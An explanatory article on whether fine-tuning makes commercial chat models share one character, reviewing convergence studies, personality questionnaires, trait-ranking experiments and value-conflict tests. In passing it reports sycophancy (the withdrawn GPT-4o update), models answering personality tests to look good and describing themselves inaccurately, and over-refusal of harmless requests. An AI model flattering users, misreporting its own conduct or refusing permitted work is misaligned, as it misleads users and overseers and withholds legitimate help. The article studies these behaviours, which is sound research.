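# Does fine-tuning give commercial language models the same assistant character, and what evidence would show it?

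## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Chat models such as ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Grok (xAI) are large language models that companies have trained to act as assistants. Competing companies train them separately, yet to people who use several, they often seem to share one orderly, agreeable, careful and mild character. The usual explanation is fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and in particular reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of answer people prefer. Whether the likeness is real is a separate question from what causes it, though people often confuse the two.

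Favourite animals make a convenient example. In *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 to name theirs, ten times each, always in a fresh chat. They answered "octopus" 37 times out of 40, and Gemini answered "dolphin" the other three times. Sean Harrington's earlier *AI loves octopuses* put the question to 22 models from five companies, 113 times each, and found less agreement. Octopus was the most common answer at 37%, ahead of dolphin and dog, but Grok 3 almost always chose the tiger and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly declined to choose.

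Harrington took this as evidence that RLHF gives models shared preferences in areas where nobody was trying to shape them. That may be true, but the test included only models that had finished training, so it can't separate the effects of different training stages. A shared preference for octopuses could equally come from the text all the models learned from, from one company training on another's outputs, or from companies wanting similar assistants.

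### How a chat model gets its character

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The resulting base model has no settled manner of its own and continues whatever text it is given in the same style, whether that text is a sermon or a quarrel.

Post-training is everything done to the model after pretraining to produce the finished assistant. Companies usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example conversations. The person or model that wrote the examples supplies their manner as well as their content.

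Preference training typically follows, using judgements of which of two answers is better. In RLHF, its best-known form, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to give higher scores to the answers people would pick. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of pairs without a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the score comes from a check such as a software test or a known solution. RLVR rewards correct answers, so any effect on character is a by-product.

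In preference training, a model can do the judging instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of written principles, and a model also makes the comparisons. Nathan Lambert, in *An Introduction to Character Training*, contrasts Anthropic's original constitution with OpenAI's Model Spec. The constitution was an input to training rather than a description of the intended result. The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI intends, so outsiders can compare the finished model with it.

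Some fine-tuning aims directly at character. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* defines character training as the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality, values and manner. Anthropic added such a step with Claude 3, hoping for traits like curiosity and open-mindedness. According to Amanda Askell, who worked on it, researchers write descriptions of the traits they want, and the model generates user questions relevant to a trait. It then writes several answers and ranks them by how well they fit the description. This step uses ordinary post-training algorithms for a narrower purpose.

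Companies treat that target as a product decision, and users notice when it changes. In April 2025 OpenAI tuned an update of GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model became so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying users within about 24 hours, as Lambert recounts.

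Preference training is a method, and the judgements fed into it can favour almost any style. Public character-training experiments, for example, have produced sarcastic and poetic versions of a single model. If two companies' models are similar after preference training, the method may push towards one character whatever the judgements are, or the companies may have rewarded the same things.

### Four claims in one

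The statement that RLHF has given all chat models one character contains at least four claims:

1. The models are alike.
2. They are more alike than a fair baseline predicts, a baseline being the amount of likeness to expect if the claim under test were false.
3. Post-training made them alike.
4. Preference training in particular made them alike.

Comparing finished models can support only the first claim. The second requires comparing those models with something else, such as people answering the same question. The third requires comparing base models with the assistants made from them. The fourth requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved before and after preference training, and commercial developers seldom publish those.

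*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) shows how the first claim can hold while the fourth fails. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree", eight times each, and allowed one word in reply. The models answered very similarly. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools, and in 28 of the 96 categories a single answer took at least 80% of the total. Parikh then gave the same prompts to openly published checkpoints. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the 105 models' most common answer 23% of the time. That share rose to 54% after SFT and 58% after DPO, then was 57% after the final round of reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the rise came before preference training. In Tülu 3 8B, a smaller model, the share rose from 5% to 22% with SFT, then fell to 19% and 18% in the later stages.

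This evidence only partly confirms even the third claim. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so some of the jump at SFT comes from the model learning to reply. Parikh therefore also looked at the probabilities inside the model, which doesn't require a reply. The OLMo base model already ranked the common answer first among roughly six leading candidates in 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and SFT didn't change that figure. In this model, SFT concentrated probability on an answer that pretraining had already made the favourite.

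None of this rules out preference training as an influence on character. Naming a tree involves neither tone nor conduct, as Parikh acknowledges, and extending the result from open models to commercial ones relies on analogy. Also, if the SFT examples came from another company's finished assistant, the model could pick up the effects of that assistant's preference training during SFT, where they would look like the results of imitation alone.

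### Alike in ideas, in style or in character

Two answers can make the same point in different words. In October 2026 the comparison site ModelCompare asked 12 models from ten labs, three times each, for their most controversial opinion of humans. *Every AI model has the same "controversial" take on humans* (2026) reports that 29 of the 35 answers said people put belonging to a group ahead of truth. The wording varied from "Humans would rather be wrong together than right alone" (Grok 4.7) to "Humans don't have beliefs; they have memberships" (Kimi K3).

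The models may be easier to tell apart by style, meaning word choice, sentence shape, length and layout. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes ChatGPT and Gemini as writing in different idioms. So two assistants could keep making the same suggestions and still sound different.

Character means the stable traits, manner and values a model shows when nobody has given it a role to play. In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) state the popular claim that fine-tuning gives commercial models the same character in this sense. They tested which of 144 traits nine models tend to express. The results were very similar across models for the traits expressed most (systematic, methodical, analytical), fairly similar for those expressed least, and much more varied for traits in between, such as poetic and playful.

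The claim concerns stable traits, and naming the octopus as a favourite animal is not one. When Schwitzgebel began new chats by asking for the models' *second* favourite animal, they chose the octopus 11 times out of 12. When he then asked for their favourite, they chose crows, ravens or the crow family in general 8 times out of 12. An answer that changes with the order of the questions is weak evidence of a lasting preference. The models' answers mostly changed in the same way, though, so the models were still alike even without a stable preference.

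Measurements can also fail to separate these objects. Many studies rely on embedding similarity, in which a model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The similarity score treats two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated. The score is easy to compute and can catch a paraphrase, but it is also affected by wordiness and formatting. In a pilot for his census, Parikh found that an embedding measure picked out Ernie 4.5, a Chinese model, as the clearest outlier in content, but the difference turned out to come from its wordiness and formatting. When Ernie 4.5 had to answer in one word, its answers placed it in the more conventional half of the models.

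### One model repeating itself, and several models agreeing

Schwitzgebel's forty answers show both repetition within a model, as when ChatGPT chose the octopus ten times out of ten, and similarity between models, as when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok chose the same animal. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) measures the two separately. They need separate measures because a model can give almost the same answer every time without matching any other model, as Grok 3 did with the tiger.

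Repetition in a chat model's answers needs explaining because the model chooses its words partly at random. It writes in small pieces, assigning a probability to every possible next piece and then drawing one according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. If two continuations have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and about 67% and 33% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more likely one. Sampled answers can still be nearly the same. For TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 in five new chats for a text cancelling dinner with a friend. All five messages apologised, none gave a reason, and two were identical.

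Sampling can also make a model look more individual than it is. WizardLM-2 was the fifth most unusual of the 105 models in the census at temperature 1, but when Parikh requested temperature 0, it became the most conventional. Its most likely answers were common ones, and its apparent originality came from wide sampling. Researchers can't always run this check, because the setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 models as served, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* confirms that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores it. For those models, a study measures the product as the company serves it and can't separate the effects of training from those of the company's settings.

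### Choosing a baseline

Any two answers to one prompt will resemble each other somewhat, since they share a language, a topic and usually a rough length. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) deals with this by taking three average distances: between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between randomly paired answers. It combines them as

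$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

N is 0 when different models' answers are as far apart as random pairs, and 1 when changing models makes no more difference than asking one model twice. In AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same*, two ChatGPT lists of 100 events had 18 events in common on average, and a ChatGPT list and a Gemini list had 14. If unrelated lists shared nothing, N would be 14/18, or about 0.78. By that measure the two companies' models behave a good deal like one model, although most of the events differ from list to list. N can therefore be high even when answers vary, as long as they vary in the same way in every model, so it doesn't show whether the models are narrow.

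People are the natural comparison for judging how narrow the models' answers are. In a standard psychology survey, 31% of people named oak as their first tree, while 95% of model answers were oak. Across 20 categories Parikh could match, the top answer made up 69% of model replies and 36% of human ones. The match is rough because the people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and he counted only the first. The models were far less concentrated than the students when asked for a country: 66% of the students named the United States, which the models named twice in 820 answers. Unlike the students, models have no home country to think of, so it's hard to say what a fair comparison would be.

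Comparison with people can sometimes explain much of what looks like a quirk of training. Fine-tuned models asked to pick a number up to ten favour 7, and so do people. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) cites surveys in which 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a digit from 0 to 9 said 7. The similarity does not extend to numbers between 1 and 20, where people reputedly favour 17 but the models' leading choice was most often 14, followed by 13.

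Another baseline tests whether models merely echo common words. Parikh calculated that if models drew from the same set of answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the most popular answer would average 12% of replies. It actually averaged 63%. Word frequency can't explain that, but subtler associations from pretraining might, as the OLMo base model's existing favourite answers suggest.

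### The rival explanations

There are five possible explanations for why commercial models seem to share an assistant character, and several could be true together. Preference training may cause the similarity, because raters everywhere like similar answers and optimization pushes every model towards them. If so, models should become more alike at that stage. Pretraining may cause it, because companies draw on much the same text, in which case base models should already lean the same way. The similarity may also come from copying, either through distillation (training one model on another's outputs) or through chatbot text that has spread across the web. Models should then resemble those whose outputs they trained on. Or each developer may have chosen this character, having decided that a calm and tidy assistant sells or is safe. The same methods would then produce a different character if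 a company asked for one. Finally, the similarity may be overstated, in which case it would shrink when measured against a fair baseline or when style is examined more closely.

Krishna and colleagues call the convergence "overdetermined", pointing to similar pretraining text, overlapping pools of raters and similar safety constraints. If they are right, experiments become harder to interpret. If either of two causes is enough to make models similar, they will stay similar when one is removed, so a researcher who removed preference training and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the training had no effect.

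## Measuring character with questionnaires and choices between traits

Psychologists usually measure people's character by asking them about it. In a typical questionnaire, someone rates statements like "I worry about things" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the ratings are combined into scores for a few broad traits. The best-known set is the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). Chat models can answer the same questionnaires, and researchers have given them many.

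Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study by Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. The study compared 70 people with seven models, including two versions of ChatGPT, Llama-3 and Gemini 2.5. Most of the seven date from 2023 and 2024. The people and models rated statements in German about the Big Five and their self-esteem, then wrote about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Each model did this ten times, producing 70 texts in total. The models described themselves in much the same way from one run to the next, and as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Ten human raters who read the texts also scored the models' texts higher than the human ones on every trait, especially emotional stability.

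*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* shows the size of such differences more clearly. Three OpenAI models each took a Big Five questionnaire 20 times, and the table shows their average scores on the 1-to-5 scale. It also shows human averages from an earlier survey, with the standard deviation among people (a measure of how widely they differ) in brackets.

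| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 (0.66) |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 (0.73) |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 (0.90) |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 (0.72) |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 (0.88) |

GPT-5 describes itself much as a pleasant, well-organised person might. It scores about 0.8 standard deviations above the human average for agreeableness and 1.6 above for conscientiousness, and plenty of people score as high. All three models come from one company, so their similar scores can't show that different companies' models have converged on the same character.

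### Small differences between models

A much wider comparison seems to show that. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

Other researchers report that models have distinct profiles. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, found significant differences among six models on four of the five traits. The review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* reports that ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Advanced and Grok have different profiles that stay consistent when researchers repeat the test.

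These findings are compatible because models can have reliably different scores that are still close together by human standards. With enough repeat runs, even a small difference becomes statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it. In the table above, GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ by 0.57 in conscientiousness. With 20 runs each, that difference is about seven times the standard error, so it is almost certainly not due to chance, but it is smaller than one standard deviation among people.

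The 3% figure may instead arise because the questionnaire misses the ways in which models differ, which is the explanation Zierahn and colleagues favour. Nearly equal scores are evidence of similar characters only if the scores measure character, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

### Why questionnaire scores can mislead

Models may answer questionnaires in ways that make a good impression. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* reports experiments in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta answered a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of varying size, with a new chat for each batch. Aadesh Salecha, one of the researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *large language models just want to be liked* that the answers moved towards the more admirable end of each trait once a batch reached 20 questions. His colleague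 Johannes Eichstaedt says this happens because the models "catch on" that they are taking a personality test. If a model has a fixed character, its answers shouldn't depend on how many questions it gets at once.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer as 50 invented people, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress shifted every model's scores on all five traits in the flattering direction. Models from all three companies have therefore learned similar standards for which answers look good. If they also apply those standards without being asked, which this result doesn't prove, their questionnaire profiles will match even if they behave differently in use.

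Fine-tuning probably strengthens models' tendency to describe themselves in socially desirable ways. Zierahn and colleagues found that fine-tuned models scored closer to the socially desirable end of the scale than their base versions did. This is some evidence that fine-tuning makes models' self-descriptions more alike, but it doesn't show whether their behavior changes in the same way.

Some models also tend to agree with a statement whatever its content. Good questionnaires guard against this with reversed items, so that an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool". Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured the bias on a scale where a consistent respondent scores 0 and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 4. About a million people averaged close to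 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, and GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but within the human range. Sühr and colleagues suggested that RLHF might be responsible, since human raters may prefer models that agree with them.

A larger study points to a broader problem. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 fine-tuned models with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire. For each respondent they took the average answer to the ordinary items, $F$, and to the reversed items, $R$. With $m$ as the midpoint of the scale, they calculated

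$$\text{trait} = m + \frac{F - R}{2}, \qquad \text{bias} = \frac{F + R}{2} - m$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, $m$ is 3. Someone who averages 4 on the ordinary neuroticism items and 2 on the reversed ones has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 1. It has agreed both that it worries and that it keeps its cool, so we can't infer anything about its neuroticism from its answers.

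Meyer and colleagues found that people who gave higher ratings to the ordinary neuroticism items tended to give lower ratings to the reversed ones (a correlation of −0.82), while models that gave higher ratings to one kind of item tended to do the same for the other (+0.68). Across the five traits, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

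Most of the differences between the models' profiles come from how they use the scale, which weakens the case that the models have distinct personalities. Once Meyer and colleagues separated out this bias, the models clustered near the midpoint of every trait. That doesn't establish that they share a personality, because a model that ignores the content of the items would also score near the midpoint.

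The study also provides evidence against RLHF as the cause of the bias. If RLHF had taught models to please people, they should agree too much, yet some of the 56 models leaned towards disagreeing. Meyer and colleagues couldn't check this directly because they tested no base models. Their sample was mostly open models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but it included ten commercial models, the kind whose character is in dispute. Across a set of personality and risk-taking measures, the commercial models had an average bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models and 0.09 for the average person.

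The five traits may be the wrong ones for describing language models. They are useful for people because answers about the same trait correlate, while the traits themselves vary fairly independently, so a sociable person may be tidy or messy. Sühr and colleagues had models answer as 100 different characters, and none of the models reproduced this pattern. Zierahn and colleagues rewrote the items to suit models, since many human items make little sense for something without a body. Four of the five traits were still nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Those four scores therefore contain little more information than a single score, which may well reflect how favourably a model describes itself.

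*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) offers some support for questionnaires. It tested models under 1,250 combinations of personal descriptions and instructions, and found the results reliable and valid for some models under particular prompts. This mainly shows that a capable model can answer consistently as the person it has been told to be, which reveals little about its default character.

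### Self-descriptions and behaviour

A questionnaire with all these faults could still be useful if its scores predicted what models do. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, using 300 new items about the habits of chat models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five consistent dimensions: responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity.

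Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of 300. Across the five dimensions, the average correlation between models' self-reports and people's ratings was 0.09, close to no relationship. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. Across all 25 models, the correlation for guardedness was −0.14, even though people rated this dimension most reliably. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, and even that is uncertain with only 25 models. *The Personality Illusion* likewise reports that models' self-reported traits do not reliably predict their behaviour.

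The Mainz finding is therefore good evidence about how models present themselves in questionnaires. But users who complain that every assistant has the same personality are reacting to the replies they get, and two models with identical questionnaire answers could reply very differently.

### Letting models choose between traits

Krishna and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether commercial models share a character. Instead of questionnaires, they used a method adapted from *Open Character Training* (2025). An instruction names two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to choose one and answer in that manner without revealing its choice. Another model then reads the reply and decides which of the two traits it shows.

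The nine models, current in early 2026, were GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B, Trinity-Mini and a version of Qwen3. Each completed 10,256 trials, with pairs drawn at random from a list of 144 traits. The list has 10,296 possible pairs, so on average each pair came up about once per model and each trait about 142 times.

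To turn the contests into a ranking, Krishna and colleagues used Elo scores, which come from chess. Suppose "calm" and "sarcastic" both start at 1000. The scores predict an even contest, so if the reply is calm, "calm" might gain 16 points and "sarcastic" lose 16, leaving them at 1016 and 984. The chance that trait A beats trait B is now

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

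where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the current scores. For "calm" this gives about 55%. If "calm" wins again, it gains only about 14.5 points because the result was slightly expected, while a loss would cost it about 17.5. After thousands of contests, traits that a model regularly shows have high scores and those it avoids have low ones.

Krishna and colleagues then compared the models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For $n$ traits without ties, the formula is

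$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a trait's two ranks. Imagine that one model ranks five traits as structured, calm, playful, poetic, foolish. A second model agrees except that it puts poetic before playful. Each of those traits has moved one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. A third model ranks them structured, poetic, playful, calm, foolish. It has completely reversed the middle three, yet its correlation with the first model is still 0.6, because the two agree about the top and bottom.

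Among the nine real models, the correlation averaged 0.763 over all 36 pairs, ranging from 0.636 for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini to 0.906 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. "Structured" ranked first for six of the models and second, sixth and ninth for the others. "Foolish" and "sycophantic" (flattering) were among the bottom 15 traits for all nine.

The models agreed most on the top 20 traits and least on those ranked 51 to 100. For each trait, Krishna and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of its nine ranks, which is small when the models agree. It averaged 9.2 for the top 20 traits, 18.5 for ranks 21 to 50, 22.5 for ranks 51 to 100 and 15.7 for the rest. If the models had ranked the traits at random, it would have been around 40. "Poetic" came close at 36.8, and "playful" reached 31.1. Krishna and colleagues conclude that models share an orderly core and get their individual personalities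 from the traits in the middle.

Part of this pattern may come from using ranks. A trait at the top of the list can only move down, while one in the middle can move either way. Scores also tend to bunch in the middle, so a small change there moves a trait past many others. The same amount of random error would therefore make models appear to disagree more about the middle traits. Running each model twice would show how much disagreement this error produces, because the middle traits would also change rank between two runs of the same model.

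### GPT-4o and GPT-5.1

Krishna and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model whose removal from ChatGPT caused protest. Its trait ranking had a correlation of 0.831 with GPT-5.1's, but some traits ranked very differently. In GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, the largest drop, and "idealistic" fell 62 places. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" from 9th to 1st. These changes fit users' complaints that the newer models felt colder.

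Two versions from one company differed about as much as models from different companies do, since their correlation of 0.831 is slightly above the average for rival companies' models and well within the range. GPT-5.1 was closer to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 than to OpenAI's GPT-4o. If there is a shared assistant character, it can change considerably within one company in a year and a half.

Krishna and colleagues, citing an industry analysis, think it highly likely that the two OpenAI models started from the same base model. If so, later training produced the differences between them, and a model's character can change a lot after pretraining. But the comparison doesn't show that post-training makes different companies' models converge, because Krishna and colleagues don't report whether GPT-4o was further from the other companies' models than GPT-5.1 is.

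### How much the agreement is worth

Many of the traits are plainly good or bad, which could explain most of the average correlation of 0.763. Few assistants would choose to be arrogant, foolish or impatient when the alternative was wise, precise or supportive. Suppose the nine models all ranked the same 72 good traits above the other 72, but ordered the traits at random within each half. Their rankings would still have an average correlation of 0.75. The variance of a list of ranks grows with the square of its length, so shuffling within the half-length lists accounts for a quarter of the total variance, and the shared division into good and bad accounts for the other three quarters.

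A correlation of about 0.76 could therefore come from little more than a shared sense of which words are compliments. The other results suggest that the models agreed on more than that. If they had ranked the traits within each half at random, the top traits would have had a spread of about 21 ranks, more than twice the 9.2 that Krishna and colleagues found. The models also had preferences among desirable traits. They all gave higher average scores to a group of "assistant" traits, such as systematic, precise and practical, than to a "creative" group that included imaginative, innovative and visionary. That comparison is slightly unfair because the creative group also contained "sarcastic" and "irreverent", though it did include clearly desirable traits such as "innovative". A common preference for order over imagination is closer to what people mean by a shared character than agreement about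 which traits are desirable.

Okada and colleagues built a questionnaire that paired almost equally flattering statements about different traits, so that models couldn't look good simply by picking the nicer one. Asking models to make a good impression then changed their scores much less, although some still shifted. Researchers who ask models to choose between traits could likewise pair "methodical" with "warm" instead of with "foolish". If the models still chose alike, their agreement would be much more convincing evidence of a shared character.

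*Open Character Training* used the same method on three small open models and found an average correlation of 0.44 on the same trait list, which rose to 0.87 after the researchers trained all three towards one loving character. The commercial models, at 0.76, look more alike than those three did before that training, so assistants don't reach this level automatically. The comparison is loose because weaker models may follow the instruction less consistently, which would lower their correlations.

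Inconsistent choices could also explain some of the apparent creativity of certain models. The models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral had the highest creative scores, close to the neutral 1000, while GPT-5.1 had the lowest at 757. On the usual Elo scale, a trait at 757 would beat one at 1000 about one time in five. Krishna and colleagues noticed that the more creative models also had scores closer together, and took this as a sign of a more neutral identity. But a model that chose at random would produce the same pattern, because all its traits, including the creative ones, would stay near 1000.

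Another problem is that the instruction names two traits and tells the model to choose one and adopt it, whereas the claim about a shared character concerns how models behave without such instructions. A model may reject the label "sycophantic" every time and still flatter its users. Models can also exaggerate the roles they are given. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models detailed invented identities and then a personality questionnaire. In the models that followed their roles most closely, characters with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, when a difference of two would count as huge among people. A reply from a model told to be poetic may therefore be weak evidence of how poetic the model usually is.

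Sometimes a model may ignore the instruction about traits and answer in its usual way. The judge must still pick a trait, and its choice would then reflect the model's default manner, which is worth measuring. But the scores mix these replies with ones that follow the instruction, with no way to tell them apart. Rating replies written without any such instruction avoids the problem.

A single judge, GLM-4.5 Air, gave all the verdicts. Krishna and colleagues chose it as the strongest model they could find that was close to a base model, hoping to avoid the preferences that heavy fine-tuning produces. They also left other GLM models out of the test, because model judges can favour models from their own family. They acknowledge that the judge may still have influenced the results. If it tends to choose "structured" in unclear cases, for example, that trait will rise in every model's ranking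 and make the models look more alike than they are. Random mistakes would add noise and lower the correlations, making the models look less alike.

Other studies suggest that such shared leanings are a real risk. Contreras had three leading models judge the same kinds of replies as his human raters, and no model judged one from its own company. The average correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.51, so the models partly agreed with people. But the models' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings, which means the models were mostly measuring length while people were also responding to something else. In the Mainz study, six chatbots rated the human writers as more open and higher in self-esteem than human raters did.

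Using more model judges doesn't necessarily help, because they may share the same bias. On responsiveness, the closest of Contreras's five dimensions to general helpfulness, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The correlation with the judges' ratings remained after accounting for length and formatting. With 25 models the evidence is only suggestive, but models may rate each other's writing as more like a good assistant's than people do. Human ratings of a few hundred replies from the trait-choice test would show whether GLM-4.5 Air has this bias.

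The choice of models also limits the result. To save money, Krishna and colleagues often tested a smaller or older member of a family, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.5. They argue that models in one family have similar abilities and make similar errors. But those models may not share a manner, especially since a company can tune a cheap, fast model for different uses from its largest one. Each trial was also a single reply, so the test couldn't detect models that begin alike and diverge over a long conversation.

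The most important limitation for the question of cause is that the test included no base models and no people. Base models would be hard to test this way, but without them we can't tell from the result which stage of training produced the agreement. People could take the test easily. If asked to answer a stranger's question either methodically or foolishly, most would presumably choose as the models did, but nobody yet knows how closely their rankings would agree.

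## Comparing how models act, and telling them apart

Contreras found that models' descriptions of themselves barely predict their replies, so the replies are better evidence of character. Most of the evidence that each company's models still have a character of their own also comes from replies. Researchers have made models choose between conflicting values, rated their behaviour in conversation and trained software to recognise which model wrote a text.

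### Choices between values

Every assistant has the same obvious way to answer a request for a soup recipe, so the answers reveal little about which values each model prioritizes. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used requests that bring two legitimate values into conflict. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. In another, a user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift, with no moral.

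The values came from an earlier list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 random pairs and had Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 write a request for each pair, plus two versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. That produced over 410,000 usable requests, and the main counts come from a varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.

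For every request, Claude 4 Opus wrote out a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and an automated step matched each reply to a point on that range. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve models' scores, taken for whichever of the two values divides them more:

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v)$$

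Zhang and colleagues counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more in the models' scores as high disagreement. Six models scoring 5 and six scoring 2 would just reach that threshold. Eleven models scoring 5 and one scoring 0 would give only 1.38, so high disagreement usually means that the models have split into groups. Scores picked at random from 0 to 6 would give about 2.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, or about 73%. This is weaker evidence of difference than it sounds, because twelve models make 66 pairs and only one pair has to disagree. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests, a little under a quarter, even though the requests were designed to divide them. It is hard to say whether a quarter is a lot without people's answers for comparison.

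The models tended to differ by company. Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity", while OpenAI's models leaned towards efficiency and professional excellence, and Gemini and Grok towards emotional depth and critical thinking. o3 was the most likely to refuse flatly, while Claude models usually explained their refusals. The companies didn't differ clearly on "business effectiveness", although some individual models expressed it 4.5 times as often as others.

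These profiles exaggerate the contrast between companies because they come only from the requests with high disagreement. In addition, Claude 4 Opus picked out the values that each model expressed *distinctively* compared with the other eleven, so the method can't measure values that all twelve expressed equally. If every reply were equally courteous, for example, courtesy would not appear in the results.

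Zhang and colleagues also looked for outliers, replies that scored at least 4 points away from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced the most. When an undecided voter demanded to know whom to vote for, Grok 4 named Kamala Harris (GPT-4.1 named Joe Biden). Claude 3.5 Sonnet's outliers were mostly refusals on moral grounds. Along with two other Claude models, it declined to write a grieving user a letter in the voice of their dead father. Grok 4's high count is partly due to which models were tested, because a reply can't be an outlier if three other models give a similar one. Claude models that act alike are therefore less likely to produce outliers, while the test included no other Grok models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's high count is more striking because four other Claude models were in the test.

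Models from the same company also differed a good deal. After Zhang and colleagues thinned out similar requests, o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini still differed by at least 3 points on 21,953 of the remaining requests. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the score uses only one result per model.

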